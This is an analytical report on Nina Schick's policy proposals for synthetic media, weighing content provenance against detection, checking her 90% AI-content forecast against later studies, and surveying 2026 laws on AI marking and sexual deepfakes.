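# Nina Schick's policy proposals for regulating synthetic media and generative AI

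## Nina Schick and the problem the proposals address

Nina Schick is an author and adviser on AI and geopolitics whose 2020 book warned that democracies were not ready for deepfakes, AI forgeries that show real people doing or saying things they never did. Since then, Schick has suggested that media files carry a record of where they came from, that makers of deepfake apps have duties, that people be protected against sexual deepfakes, that the public know what the technology can do, and that governments and industry write the rules together. No single document contains all of these ideas, and some are firm recommendations while others are options that Schick mentions in passing.

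Schick came to AI from politics. According to Harry Walker Agency's *Nina Schick*, a speaker biography, she worked on British and European Union policy for a decade and on Emmanuel Macron's 2017 presidential campaign. In "Faking it", a 2023 essay for the journal of the Royal Society of Arts (RSA) in London, Schick recalls that she first came across AI-generated media in 2017, while advising Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary-general of NATO, and Joe Biden. Later biographies say she advised or briefed President Biden, but in 2017 he was a former vice-president. Schick has no technical background, as she said in an interview for Poughia's *Conversations with Trailblazing Women* (2025).

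After the book, Schick started a Substack newsletter, "The Era of Generative AI", and founded Tamang Ventures, an advisory firm. A 2023 biography from SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, lists among her clients Truepic, which sells technology for authenticating media, and Synthesia, which sells AI-generated video. The speaker biography describes these as "advisory and equity roles", so Schick has a financial interest in at least part of what she recommends.

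### The terms

Synthetic media is the broadest of the terms that recur in Schick's work. In an essay for the accountancy body ICAEW, she defines it as any video, audio, image or text that AI generates or manipulates. An AI-generated portrait of a person who never existed is synthetic media and may be harmless.

"Deepfake" is a narrower term than "synthetic media", and Schick has defined it in two ways. The book, in a passage that Kirkus Reviews quotes, keeps the word for synthetic media that works as disinformation or misinformation. "Faking it" later defines a deepfake as AI-generated content that simulates someone saying or doing something they never did, whatever the purpose. The second definition is more useful, since it also covers fakes that people make of themselves for a demonstration. Schick's example is the March 2022 video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appears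 to tell the army to surrender. Soon afterwards, Europol, the EU's police agency, noted in its report *Facing reality?* (2022) that nobody had yet verified whether the video was a real deepfake or some other kind of fake.

A cheapfake misleads through crude editing or a false caption, without any AI. An August 2020 review of the book on the website Reaction described a hypothetical example from that year's American election, in which Donald Trump posts a clumsily edited or out-of-context clip of a ballot box disappearing from a van a week before voting closes.

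Schick took the term "Infocalypse" from the technologist Aviv Ovadya. It means an information environment too corrupt for anyone to trust. As an example, the same review describes how Russian outlets and bots denied the 2014 invasion of Ukraine so persistently that respectable Western analysts spent years debating whether Russia was right.

The liar's dividend is the advantage a dishonest person gains from the mere existence of fakes. For example, a politician filmed taking a bribe can say that AI made the video.

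### From cheap fakes to general distrust

Schick traces the problem to before AI, when the internet, social media and smartphones had already made it easy to spread falsehoods quickly. She told Astorga, in *Generative artificial intelligence is going to change what it means to be human*, that disinformation on Facebook was part of the reason for the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya in Myanmar. "Faking it" adds a second kind of damage, which requires no malice and which Schick calls "censorship through noise". There is so much material that people cannot work out which messages deserve attention, so a true report can go unnoticed even if nobody deletes it.

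AI makes convincing fakes easy to produce. Cloning a face or a voice takes less and less source material. Schick told Astorga that by mid-2023 some companies said they could synthesise a voice from three seconds of audio. That is short enough to make anyone who has left a voicemail a possible target.

Schick expects AI to become the normal way to produce text, pictures, audio and video, mostly for ordinary purposes. Once that happens, knowing that AI helped make a file will not help people much in judging whether it is deceptive, so she puts more hope in recording where media comes from than in detecting AI after the fact.

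The last step is the loss of trust. People may believe false material, or they may stop believing true material because they know how easily AI could have produced it. Schick regards the second as the deeper danger. A video of a human rights abuse is weaker evidence if the abuser can dismiss it as fake, and in her view a democracy cannot function without some medium of information that its citizens agree to trust.

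A liar can dismiss a real video as fake, and so benefit from the "liar's dividend", as soon as the public knows that AI can fake a video, which happened long before AI made most of what is online. Schick's argument about trust could therefore hold even if her argument about volume fails. But "Faking it" contains no measurement of trust. Its evidence consists of the Zelensky video, which was quickly exposed as fake, and of fraud. Schick cites more than $1.7 million lost over six months in 2021 to scams such as one that impersonated Elon Musk, and roughly $3.4 billion lost to criminals who run up debts under deepfake identities. These are examples of fakes that deceived people or were meant to, but none shows people rejecting something true.

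### The 90% forecast

On 13 January 2023, Schick told Yahoo Finance Live, "I think we might reach 90% of online content generated by AI by 2025". MacDailyNews' *90% of online content could be generated by Generative AI by 2025* (2023) reported the remark the same day, and PetaPixel's *90% of Online Content Could be Generated by AI by 2025* (2023) did so four days later.

Other versions of the prediction give different dates. SAG-AFTRA's biography says that the 2020 book predicted over 90% by 2030. Europol's report gave "as much as 90%" by 2026 and attributed the estimate to "experts", but its footnote cites only Schick's book. Victor Riparbelli, the chief executive of Synthesia, made a similar prediction around the time of the book. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, Riparbelli (2025) recalls forecasting 95% by 2025 and concedes that the current share is hard to measure.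 Since Schick advises Synthesia, the two forecasts may not be independent.

The meaning of the figure also shifted. At a panel during the CES technology fair, also in January 2023, Schick's 90% covered content that AI may have generated "at least in part", according to RightsTech's *CES* (2023). Later that year she told Astorga that the figure stood for a view that most content would soon have "some layer of AI creation to it", and gave Instagram and TikTok filters as early examples. Counting filtered pictures makes this a much weaker claim than one that AI will write 90% of web pages.

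Researchers have since measured the first kind of claim, at least for text. The most thorough attempt, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. The researchers ran AI detectors over the text and corrected statistically for false positives and false negatives. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was lowest, at 11.6%, on the few hundred domains at the centre of the web's link network, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and was 27.5% on the small businesses, local organisations and personal sites at its edge.

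Other counts differ mainly because they count different things:

- In July 2026 one in ten of 10,000 English-language pages showed signs of AI writing, according to Pew Research Center's *Weekly Roundup*. Pew did not correct for detector error as Visokay and colleagues did, which may explain part of the gap between the two figures.
- Among pages in that crawl with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%, as Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* sets out. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry such a date, and they are not a random subset.
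- Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, also arrived at about 35%, for websites new to the Internet Archive by mid-2025.
- The highest figure comes from the marketing agency Graphite, whose analysis appears in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). AI has produced most of the text in around half of new English-language articles since early 2025, and that share has stopped rising.

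Taken literally, then, the forecast was wrong for text by a wide margin. Visokay and colleagues put recent growth at 8.1 percentage points a year, and extrapolating at that pace gives about 19% for the end of 2025 and just under 60% for the end of 2030. Growth would have to speed up a good deal more for the forecast to come true even by the later date in SAG-AFTRA's biography. It has sped up before, from 4.6 points a year between early 2023 and early 2025.

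None of these studies covers images, audio or video, where the share could be quite different. Nobody has tested the looser claim about "some layer" of AI. It probably can't be tested until someone decides whether a filter, a spelling correction or a phone camera's automatic processing counts. Schick's case against depending on detection relies on AI being nearly everywhere, which, as of late 2026, is still a prediction for written material.

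### Where the proposals appear, and how the emphasis moved

Most of the policy ideas come from two periods, 2020 to 2021 and 2023. The main statements are these:

- **August 2020.** The book comes out in Britain as Hachette's *Deep Fakes and the Infocalypse* (2020); the American title is *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*. It ends with a programme of action for individuals, companies and governments.
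- **December 2020.** In "Don't underestimate the cheapfake", an essay for *MIT Technology Review*, Schick points out that political manipulation does not need AI to do harm.
- **The period of the book.** Besides the ICAEW essay, there are remarks to the marketing publication WARC, where Schick speaks of a moral duty to settle the framework for synthetic media before it is everywhere. She gives it five or six years.
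- **February 2021.** Schick tells Businesses Grow (2021), a marketing site, that synthetic content will change how people communicate and how they perceive the world.
- **April 2023.** Schick, Truepic and the studio Revel.ai release a deepfake of Schick, with her permission, that carries a signed label identifying it as synthetic. Truepic's *First Digitally Transparent "Deepfake" Video Charts Path to More Authentic Internet* (2023) is the company's own announcement, and Axios' *A convincing AI-made video that tells on itself* (2023) is an outside report.
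- **Later in 2023.** "Faking it" and the Astorga interview belong here, as does a conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris on regulation and on authentication as against detection, which Fountain lists.
- **2025.** The interviews turn to business and the economy. Those in Poughia's series and in Dallaway (2025), in *Nina Schick*, contain nearly the same answers and amount to one statement.
- **January 2026.** Schick gives a long interview on AI and world power, which Digital Disruption's *AI, Power, and the New Global Order with Nina Schick* (2026) dates to the 26th.

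The book is largely about Russia, China and how Americans were deceiving one another, and it presents AI as about to make all of this worse. By 2023 Schick was describing generative AI as a "combustion engine" for human creativity and intelligence. She told Astorga that she had started from the risks, but that working with start-ups had led her to see misinformation as only one aspect of the technology. Since 2025 her theme has been what she calls "Industrial Intelligence", the idea that AI is a source of hard power and depends on energy, chips and computing capacity. A 2026 conference of the industrial software company AVEVA billed her as a "Sovereign AI Strategist".

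By the January 2026 interview, Schick's focus had moved far from deepfakes. In the transcript, Info-Tech Research Group's *The AI World Order*, she recalls the fears of 2017, including sexual deepfakes and fraud, and says that "all of that is playing out", but she proposes nothing about labels, provenance or deepfake law. She now argues that the biggest risk to democracies is failing to use AI to rebuild their prosperity and security, and she doubts that Europe will be a contender at all. Her speaking agency advertises eight talks, on subjects including chips, energy, NATO and China, and none is about deepfakes. The agency still lists Truepic among the firms she advises.

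## Recording where media comes from instead of trying to detect fakes

Schick's most developed proposal is that media should carry a record of where it came from, so that people don't have to work out afterwards whether AI made it. In Schick and Durbin's *The Future of Information Integrity*, an Information Security Forum podcast, Schick says authentication should become "the norm rather than the exception".

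Detection means examining a finished file for signs that AI made or altered it, for example an unnatural noise pattern in a photograph. A watermark is a signal embedded in the content itself, often as tiny pixel changes that software can find but people can't see. A visible label is a notice for the audience, such as "AI-generated" under a video. Provenance is a record of the file's history, including which camera or program made it, when, and any later changes. Of these, only detection works without the cooperation of whoever made the file or the AI tool behind it.

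### Schick's case against detection

Schick told Astorga that she prefers provenance to detection because no single detector works on everything and generators will keep evolving to evade them. She also expects AI to be in most content, which would make its presence a poor sign of deception.

Detectors are unreliable on single files. Visokay and colleagues could correct for detector errors across millions of web pages, but a journalist can't do that with one suspicious clip. People also do badly by eye. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which participants performed near chance at telling synthetic faces from real ones and rated the synthetic faces as more trustworthy.

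The arms race is also real, but Schick concludes too much from it. In her 2023 essay for the RSA, she says that trying to detect everything AI makes "will be futile" if AI drives all information creation. The NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance that the American intelligence agency wrote with cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada and Britain, also calls detection a game of cat and mouse, but expects it to remain necessary because some people who make or share media will not disclose its origin. That seems right, since a detector that will be out of date next year can still catch a fake today. Attackers also learn to remove watermarks, so the arms race is a problem for watermarking as well as detection.

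Schick's point about AI being everywhere holds even if her forecast is wrong, since harmless synthetic media and cheapfakes already exist. But it also weakens part of her remedy. The RSA essay proposes a marker that lets anyone verify whether AI made a file. If AI has touched nearly everything, that marker will be as uninformative as a detector's result, and the useful information will be who signed the file and what they changed.

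Schick's comparison with food labels fits this version better. A list of ingredients helps shoppers choose but leaves the decision to them. Schick, who calls adjudicating the truth "a fool's errand", likewise wants people to decide for themselves what to trust.

### How a signed file works

The technical standard that Schick recommends comes from C2PA, a coalition founded in 2021 whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Truepic. Its records are called Content Credentials. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes the machinery in detail, and in outline it works like this:

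1. A camera, an editing program or an AI generator writes statements about the file, such as what made it, when, and with which edits.
2. The software computes a hash, a short code calculated from the file's data. Changing the data changes the hash, so the hash ties the statements to this particular file.
3. The signer signs the statements and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, but only someone with the key can produce it.
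4. A certificate from a recognised authority links the key to a named signer, much as certificates do for secure websites.
5. The viewer's software repeats the calculation and checks the signature and certificate. If someone has altered the protected data, the check fails.
6. The software shows the viewer the result, usually behind an icon.

A deepfake of Schick that came out in April 2023 shows how this can work. Ibrahim (2023), a Truepic executive, gives its title as "Mirror of Reflection" in a written statement, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. The studio Revel.ai generated a synthetic Schick delivering a message, and Truepic signed the video file with a certificate issued for that file alone. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Project Demonstrates Potential of New Transparency Standard for Synthetic Media*, Truepic's chief executive, Jeff McGregor, explained that viewers can hover over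 an icon in the top right corner to see that the video contains AI-generated content, that Revel.ai made it, and on what date.

McGregor also said that tampering breaks the signature and makes the icon disappear. An expert comparing the two copies would notice. But someone who had never seen the original would see a video of Schick with no icon, like almost every other video online. The icon also appears only in players that support the standard, and at the time no large video platform did.

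This is hard to reconcile with Schick's statement in the RSA essay that the marker is "baked in and cannot be removed or faked". Truepic claims only that the record is tamper-evident, meaning that checking it will reveal whether it has been changed.

McGregor, a Truepic executive, told Hendrix that credentials still needed platforms' support and that some platforms would probably need "legislative pressure" before they displayed them. Ibrahim, also a Truepic executive, later told the Senate forum that platforms must not strip credentials out. In her essay, Schick says that society must adopt an open standard and show the mark on email, YouTube and social media, but she doesn't propose a law to make platforms comply.

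### A test case without AI

One of Schick's own examples is a good test of this idea. *Don't Underestimate the Cheapfake* (Schick, 2023), a repost of a December 2020 essay, describes a picture that the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian pinned to his Twitter profile on 30 November 2020. It shows a grinning soldier standing on an Australian flag and holding a bloodied knife to a boy's throat. Australia's prime minister demanded an apology, and Beijing refused. Schick calls the picture a cheapfake that a Photoshop novice could have made.

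A rule requiring labels on AI content would not have covered this picture, because it was made without AI. A detector trained to find AI would have correctly found none, and a viewer could easily have taken that result to mean the picture was genuine. A detector for ordinary photo editing might have caught the fake, although Schick thought a close look was enough.

The lack of a credential would have meant nothing in 2020, when C2PA did not yet exist, and it would mean little now, because most genuine pictures have none. A credential could have helped if the picture's maker had used software that logged each edit and had left the log in place, but a propagandist is unlikely to do that. If the ministry had signed the finished picture, a valid credential would have confirmed only that the ministry published it, which was already known.

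The underlying accusation was not invented either. Australia's defence force had just reported credible information that 25 of its soldiers were involved in the murders of 39 Afghan civilians and prisoners. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* points out that a credential can document how somebody produced a file but does not verify that the event in the picture took place.

Provenance would be more useful to someone who had a genuine photograph of such a killing and expected the army to call it fake. Truepic and Microsoft built a provenance system for Ukraine that signs pictures as they are taken. According to Ibrahim, a Ukrainian organisation used it to document the destruction of more than 600 cultural heritage sites, and the organisation says prosecutors have opened at least ten investigations using the images. This is the best evidence for Schick's proposal, and it concerns real media rather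 than deepfakes.

### Objections to relying on provenance

Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Engineers address this by adding a watermark and a fingerprint, a code calculated from how the content looks or sounds. Software can then use either one to look up the lost record in a database. In *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report, Young, Vaughan and colleagues recommend linking a signed record with an invisible watermark. They also expect that state-backed attackers could defeat signed records, watermarks and fingerprints. Microsoft is a founder of C2PA, so it has no reason to exaggerate these weaknesses.

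People who want to deceive will not sign their fakes, or will strip the credentials that their AI tool adds. Defenders reply that the system is meant for honest people. If a politician signs every official video, the NSA guidance argues, it becomes harder to pass off a fake as theirs. But this works only if the audience grows suspicious of unsigned files, and many honest people will produce unsigned files because they have old phones, use software that drops the data or have good reasons to stay anonymous. The guidance says that missing provenance should not automatically make media less trustworthy, but warns that widespread adoption may lead the public to believe it does.

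An early experiment suggests the worry is justified. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, showed 595 people in the United States and Britain nine posts each, with images or videos, in an imitation Twitter feed. Participants rated on five-point scales how much they trusted each item and how far they agreed with a claim about it, then rated the same posts again with provenance information added. About half of the participants saw some records marked "incomplete" (an edit had gone unrecorded) or "invalid" (someone had tampered with the record).

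Provenance did help people recognise fakes. When the record showed that someone had combined several images to deceive, average agreement with the false claim fell by 0.82 to 0.92 points. Honest media suffered when the record was faulty:

| Record shown with honest media | Change in trust | Change in agreement with the true claim |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, in a feed that also had faulty records | +0.19 | +0.20 |
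| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 |

So a broken record reduced belief in true material more than a good record corrected belief in false material. Participants seem to have confused whether the record was intact with whether the picture was true. The figures warrant some caution because the "incomplete" result for honest media rests on a single news article, and participants who rate the same post twice may guess that the researchers expect a change. The study also tested faulty records rather than missing ones, which are far more common. Three of its five authors worked for Adobe or the BBC, both members of C2PA, so they had little motive to find a problem. In January 2026 Young and colleagues were still calling for research into how to display credentials without misleading people.

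Credentials also raise privacy problems because they can include the photographer's name and location. In its own assessment of harms, which World Privacy Forum quotes, the coalition acknowledges that use of the tools "may result in human rights violations". Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical documentary filmmaker who wants to leak footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously, but whose identity a marking mandate might expose. The usual reply is that credentials for camera footage should be optional and that people can remove sensitive details. Truepic, which Schick advises, also takes this position, so her wish to make authentication the norm goes further than the company does.

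C2PA's privacy protections have weakened its security. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), an independent security analysis, concludes that the C2PA specifications do not meet their own security goals. To protect privacy, the standard lets a camera leave location data outside the signature, where someone can alter it unnoticed. It also makes checking for revoked certificates optional, for the same reason. Nikon revoked a certificate in November 2025 after one of its cameras had signed an AI image. Months later, one approved checking tool still accepted the image's signature, while another rejected it.

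Some signed files also fail verification within months because their certificates expire. Golaszewski and colleagues think the idea is promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. One of them works at the NSA, which had urged early adoption fifteen months earlier. Better specifications could fix most of these faults, and a 2026 version of the standard has adopted some of the suggestions, but for now the claim "cannot be faked" is also wrong.

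### Schick's interest in Truepic

Truepic sells the certificates and software that this proposal requires. McGregor told Hendrix that every piece of content generated on the internet should be signed, for fractions of a penny each, so the universal adoption Schick recommends would create a very large market for the company. Schick has been only partly open about her advisory role at Truepic. She told Astorga that "one of the companies that I advise" uses this kind of cryptography, without naming it. The RSA essay lists four members of C2PA but not Truepic, and its author note doesn't mention the advisory role.

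This interest does not make Schick's argument wrong. Four governments' security agencies recommend the same technology and have nothing to sell, and Truepic's competitors can use it because the standard is open. The interest is a better reason to discount the claims on which Schick goes further than everyone else. Truepic's Ibrahim was more careful than Schick, the company's adviser, telling the Senate forum that an open standard is not "a silver bullet" and that credentials are not instant indicators of truth or falsehood.

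### What the law requires in late 2026

European law mainly requires AI output to be marked, which is narrower than recording the origin of all media. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, companies that provide generative AI must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher. People and organisations that use AI to publish deepfakes, or text on matters of public interest, must label them visibly. Text doesn't need this visible label if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

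These rules have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly beforehand. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency duties. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, it also gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. That grace period has ended.

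A voluntary code explains how to comply. The European Commission announced the final text on 10 June in a press release, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). According to the release, companies that sign will be able to use the code to demonstrate compliance once the Commission and the EU's AI Board have approved it.

The first big dispute was over watermarking text. Anthropic signed the code and said it would watermark text from new models worldwide. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, explains the general method. At each step, a secret key divides the reasonable next words into two groups, and the model is slightly more likely to choose from one of them. Someone with the key can't detect this from a single word, but can see the pattern over 500 or 1,000 words.

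Some critics said this must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

The complaint about scope is more serious. The Act exempts help with standard editing, such as correcting grammar, but Anthropic's watermark also appears when a person writes a text and Claude only proofreads it. An entirely AI-written article, however, can appear without a visible label if a human editor signs off on it. In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), Mike Masnick objects that the mark shows only whether AI was used, and he expects people to use it to accuse honest writers of cheating. His objection is very close to Schick's own reason for doubting detection,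 because a mark that shows only that AI was involved becomes less useful as more people use AI for ordinary work.

The marks are also hard for the public to use. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced the watermark in October and that the company's own tests showed editing can weaken it. *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reported that the public still had no effective tools for checking text by 2 December. Young and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit a freely available watermark reader unless providers add further safeguards.

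China requires providers to mark AI-generated content and to label it conspicuously where it might mislead the public, and forbids anyone from removing the labels.

California comes closest to what Schick and Truepic want. Young and colleagues summarised its AI Transparency Act in January 2026, while legislators were still amending it. The duties arrive in stages:

- Since August 2026, AI providers have had to attach a hidden disclosure to their output, including the provider's name and the creation date, offer users a visible one, and give the public a tool for checking.
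- From January 2027, large platforms must look for standard provenance data in what people post, keep it where technically feasible, and show it to users.
- From January 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and recorders sold in the state must offer buyers the option of adding provenance data to what they capture.

The platform duty is the legislative pressure that McGregor asked for in 2023. The rule for cameras extends provenance to real media but keeps it optional. The law also calls for disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which Young and colleagues say is not technically possible. They also worry that platforms could comply by displaying any widely used kind of metadata, including older, unsigned kinds that anyone can edit.

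## Duties on deepfake apps and laws against sexual deepfakes

A provenance record, which can help viewers decide whether to believe a picture, does little for a woman whose face someone has put into a pornographic video, because the video can humiliate her even when every viewer knows that AI made it. Schick's *How You Can End Up in a Porn Without Even Knowing It*, a 2020 article for the American news site the Daily Beast, presents this abuse as the start of a threat to everyone's civil liberties.

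Schick expects the technique to spread from celebrities to private people and from pornography to fraud, and to end in the liar's dividend, in which people reject genuine footage as fake. One of her examples of this is Winnie Heartstrong, a Republican candidate for Congress, who published a 23-page document in June 2020 claiming that the video of George Floyd's death was a deepfake. The later essay "Faking it" has no real case like this, though Schick admits that Heartstrong's theory was easy to dismiss.

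The article proposes no remedy. It also treats the abuse of women largely as a sign of a broader problem, although the abuse and the broader problem need different policies. Better authentication would make real footage harder to deny, but it would not stop anyone from making or sharing sexual deepfakes.

### Two options for deepfake apps

Schick's ideas about deepfake apps come from *Deepfake apps are here and we can’t let them run amok* (Schick and Ajder, 2023), an article she wrote for WIRED UK with Henry Ajder, a deepfake researcher. The 2023 date is from a repost on Schick's website. The article dates from around the end of 2020, since it describes as recent a discovery that Ajder's team published in October 2020.

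By then anyone with a phone could swap faces with a celebrity. Reface, a Ukrainian face-swapping app, had passed 20 million downloads by mid-August 2020. The results were crude, and a convincing fake still took money and skill. The creators of *South Park* employed 20 deepfake and effects specialists on their satire *Sassy Justice* and said the first 15-minute video had cost millions. Schick and Ajder argue that such technical limits restrained the apps more than any safeguards did, and that competition would remove those limits. Reface's chief executive was already promising better quality and full-body swaps.

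They also doubt that voluntary safeguards will work. A detector is useless if platforms don't run it, and users can crop out a visible watermark. So they float two options, without demanding either:

- App stores could enforce a safety framework. Developers would have to assess how people might misuse an app, limit what users can do without authenticating themselves, and hold back any capability whose risks they cannot yet reduce.
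- Legislators could make developers answerable for misuse through fines, damages, removal from stores or criminal charges.

The store framework can act before anyone gets hurt, but it lets Apple and Google decide which apps are acceptable. Under liability, courts and regulators decide, usually after the harm. The effect of liability also depends heavily on the standard of fault. If developers had to pay for every misuse, few could afford to offer a photo editor, but a rule that covered only deliberate abuse would miss careless companies.

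### The Telegram bot

Both options would be hard to apply to the article's example, a bot on the messaging app Telegram that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Schick and Ajder report more than 100,000 such images of women and minors, in channels with over 100,000 members. Most victims seemed to be private individuals rather than celebrities, according to the British magazine UnHerd.

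Users needed only Telegram, so Apple and Google had no separate deepfake app to review. They could have threatened to remove Telegram itself from their stores, but that would have been a drastic step against a service with hundreds of millions of users, and people could still have reached it through a web browser. Labelling the pictures as AI-generated would not have undone the harm either. The bot's users knew the pictures were fake because they had ordered them, and a labelled picture can still humiliate the woman in it.

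Developer liability suits the bot better, since its only purpose was to make fake nude images of women. But it requires a defendant the court can find. The bot apparently ran on a version of DeepNude, an app whose makers withdrew it in 2019, soon after it attracted attention, when other people already had the code.

Open-source models pose the same problem on a larger scale. Anyone who downloads such a model can run it privately and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the original developer cannot switch it off. Making the developer liable for every later modification would come close to banning open release. A more workable rule would hold developers responsible for what a model does as released or after trivial changes, and hold anyone who makes larger changes responsible for their effects. Victims would still have no practical remedy when that person is anonymous.

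The company behind a general-purpose image generator is easy to find, but most of what people do with the tool is lawful, so a ban on tools made for abuse will not cover it.

### App stores as enforcers

App stores have a poor record with the apps they control. In 2021, Google took down a face-swapping app's page after learning of "Deepfake porn" advertisements for it on adult sites, The Japan Times (2021) reported. The page returned about two weeks later, with its age rating changed from Everyone to Teen.

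Five years later, developers were hiding sexual deepfake tools in more than 400 apps and domains that claimed to offer services such as pet portraits and language lessons, according to Patel (2026) in *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds*. Developers who hide these tools will not write honest threat assessments, so the framework would work only if app stores kept testing apps after approving them.

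Outside pressure has had some effect. In July 2026, Apple and Google received cease-and-desist letters over 13 apps, as Tate (2026) reported in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*. Apple explicitly banned disguised "nudify" apps in October, but Sherman (2026) points out in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that its existing rules already prohibited them. Sherman, who campaigns on the issue for the women's rights group UltraViolet, also cites an estimate that the two companies made $3.9 billion from nudify apps. That total appears to include Grok, a general chatbot, so some of it may come from ordinary use. Still, app stores earn commission on the apps they are supposed to police, which is a good reason to have a regulator oversee any framework they run.

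### Stricter and narrower proposals

The February 2024 open letter *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* goes further than Schick and Ajder. It calls for criminal penalties for anyone who knowingly creates or helps spread harmful deepfakes. Developers and distributors would have to prevent their products from making such deepfakes, and would be liable if their safeguards were too easy to get round.

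In *Combatting deepfakes* (2024), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argue for a ban with duties along the whole supply chain, back to the companies that provide models and computing power. They reason that there are only a few such companies, while the billions of potential creators are too many for police to monitor. But a company that rents out computers often cannot see what its customers generate, and making it check would require extensive surveillance. A general ban would also need exceptions for satire such as *Sassy Justice* and for deepfakes that people make of themselves, as Schick did with Truepic.

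Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, would instead put duties on the businesses that abusive sites depend on, including app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars. They favour "failure to prevent" liability on a British model, under which a company is generally not liable if it can show it took adequate precautions. Suppliers could then be held liable even when the developer is anonymous.

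Their evidence comes from a search of 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, but only eight had manipulated images that were live at the time. Another category, covering 22 members, is "gateway" pages, which put links to nudify tools beside a politician's biography or portrait. A law that only requires the removal of images would not cover those pages.

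Mathilde Pavis, a legal scholar who specialises in performers' rights, focuses on platforms' incentives. That approach matters most once someone is spreading an image. Targeted criminal law is even narrower, because it punishes the person who makes or shares an image but does not restrict the tool. It poses little risk to lawful software, but the police have to identify an offender, and by then the image may have spread.

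### Whom the law binds

By late 2026 most of these ideas had become law somewhere. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, found that many jurisdictions punish sharing and that a smaller but growing number also punish creation. The main laws differ in whom they bind:

| Law | Whom it binds | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Sharers and platforms | Bans knowing publication; platforms must remove images within 48 hours of a valid request |
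| England and Wales, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | People who make or request an image | Bans intentional creation or solicitation without consent or a reasonable belief in it |
| South Korean law | Makers, buyers, owners and viewers | Up to seven years in prison for creation, three for possession or viewing |
| Australian federal law | Sharers | Up to six years in prison, or seven if the sharer also made or altered the material |
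| EU AI Act | Developers and users of AI systems | Bans tools and uses that produce such material |

The American law does not ban making nudify tools. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, its criminal provisions took effect in May 2025 and its duties on platforms took effect a year later. Platforms that break the removal rules face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

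The gap showed when the FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, sent warning letters to 12 nudify companies, objecting that they appeared to have no process for victims to request the removal of images. A company could apparently answer that complaint by adding a removal form and acting on requests, while continuing to sell the tool. The letters were not a formal finding of a violation, according to the FTC's template. Authorities have also begun seizing domains under the Act, according to *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* by NCOSE, a group that campaigned for the law.

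In England and Wales, the creation offence would cover the Telegram bot's customers even if they never shared a picture. The British government announced in December 2025 that it would also outlaw creating and supplying nudification tools, which would apply to developers. Platforms also have duties, and in September Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against the spread of illegal intimate deepfakes.

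Denmark's likeness bill, which its government proposed in 2025, would amend copyright law to give people rights over realistic imitations of their face, body and voice, including imitations that are not sexual. It is aimed at people who share imitations and platforms that carry them. Victims could demand removal, but developers could keep offering the tools used to make the imitations.

European Union law now comes closest to the developer liability that Schick and Ajder floated. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without explicit consent. Under the European Union's amending regulation, a developer breaks the ban in either of two situations:

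- Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A user breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material. This is a sensible way to assign fault. The bot would be banned under the intended-purpose rule, while the maker of a general image generator can comply by taking adequate precautions. It is less clear how the regulation treats open-source models. Under the regulation, corrective measures should be reasonable given how a developer released a system, but a developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open models explicitly.

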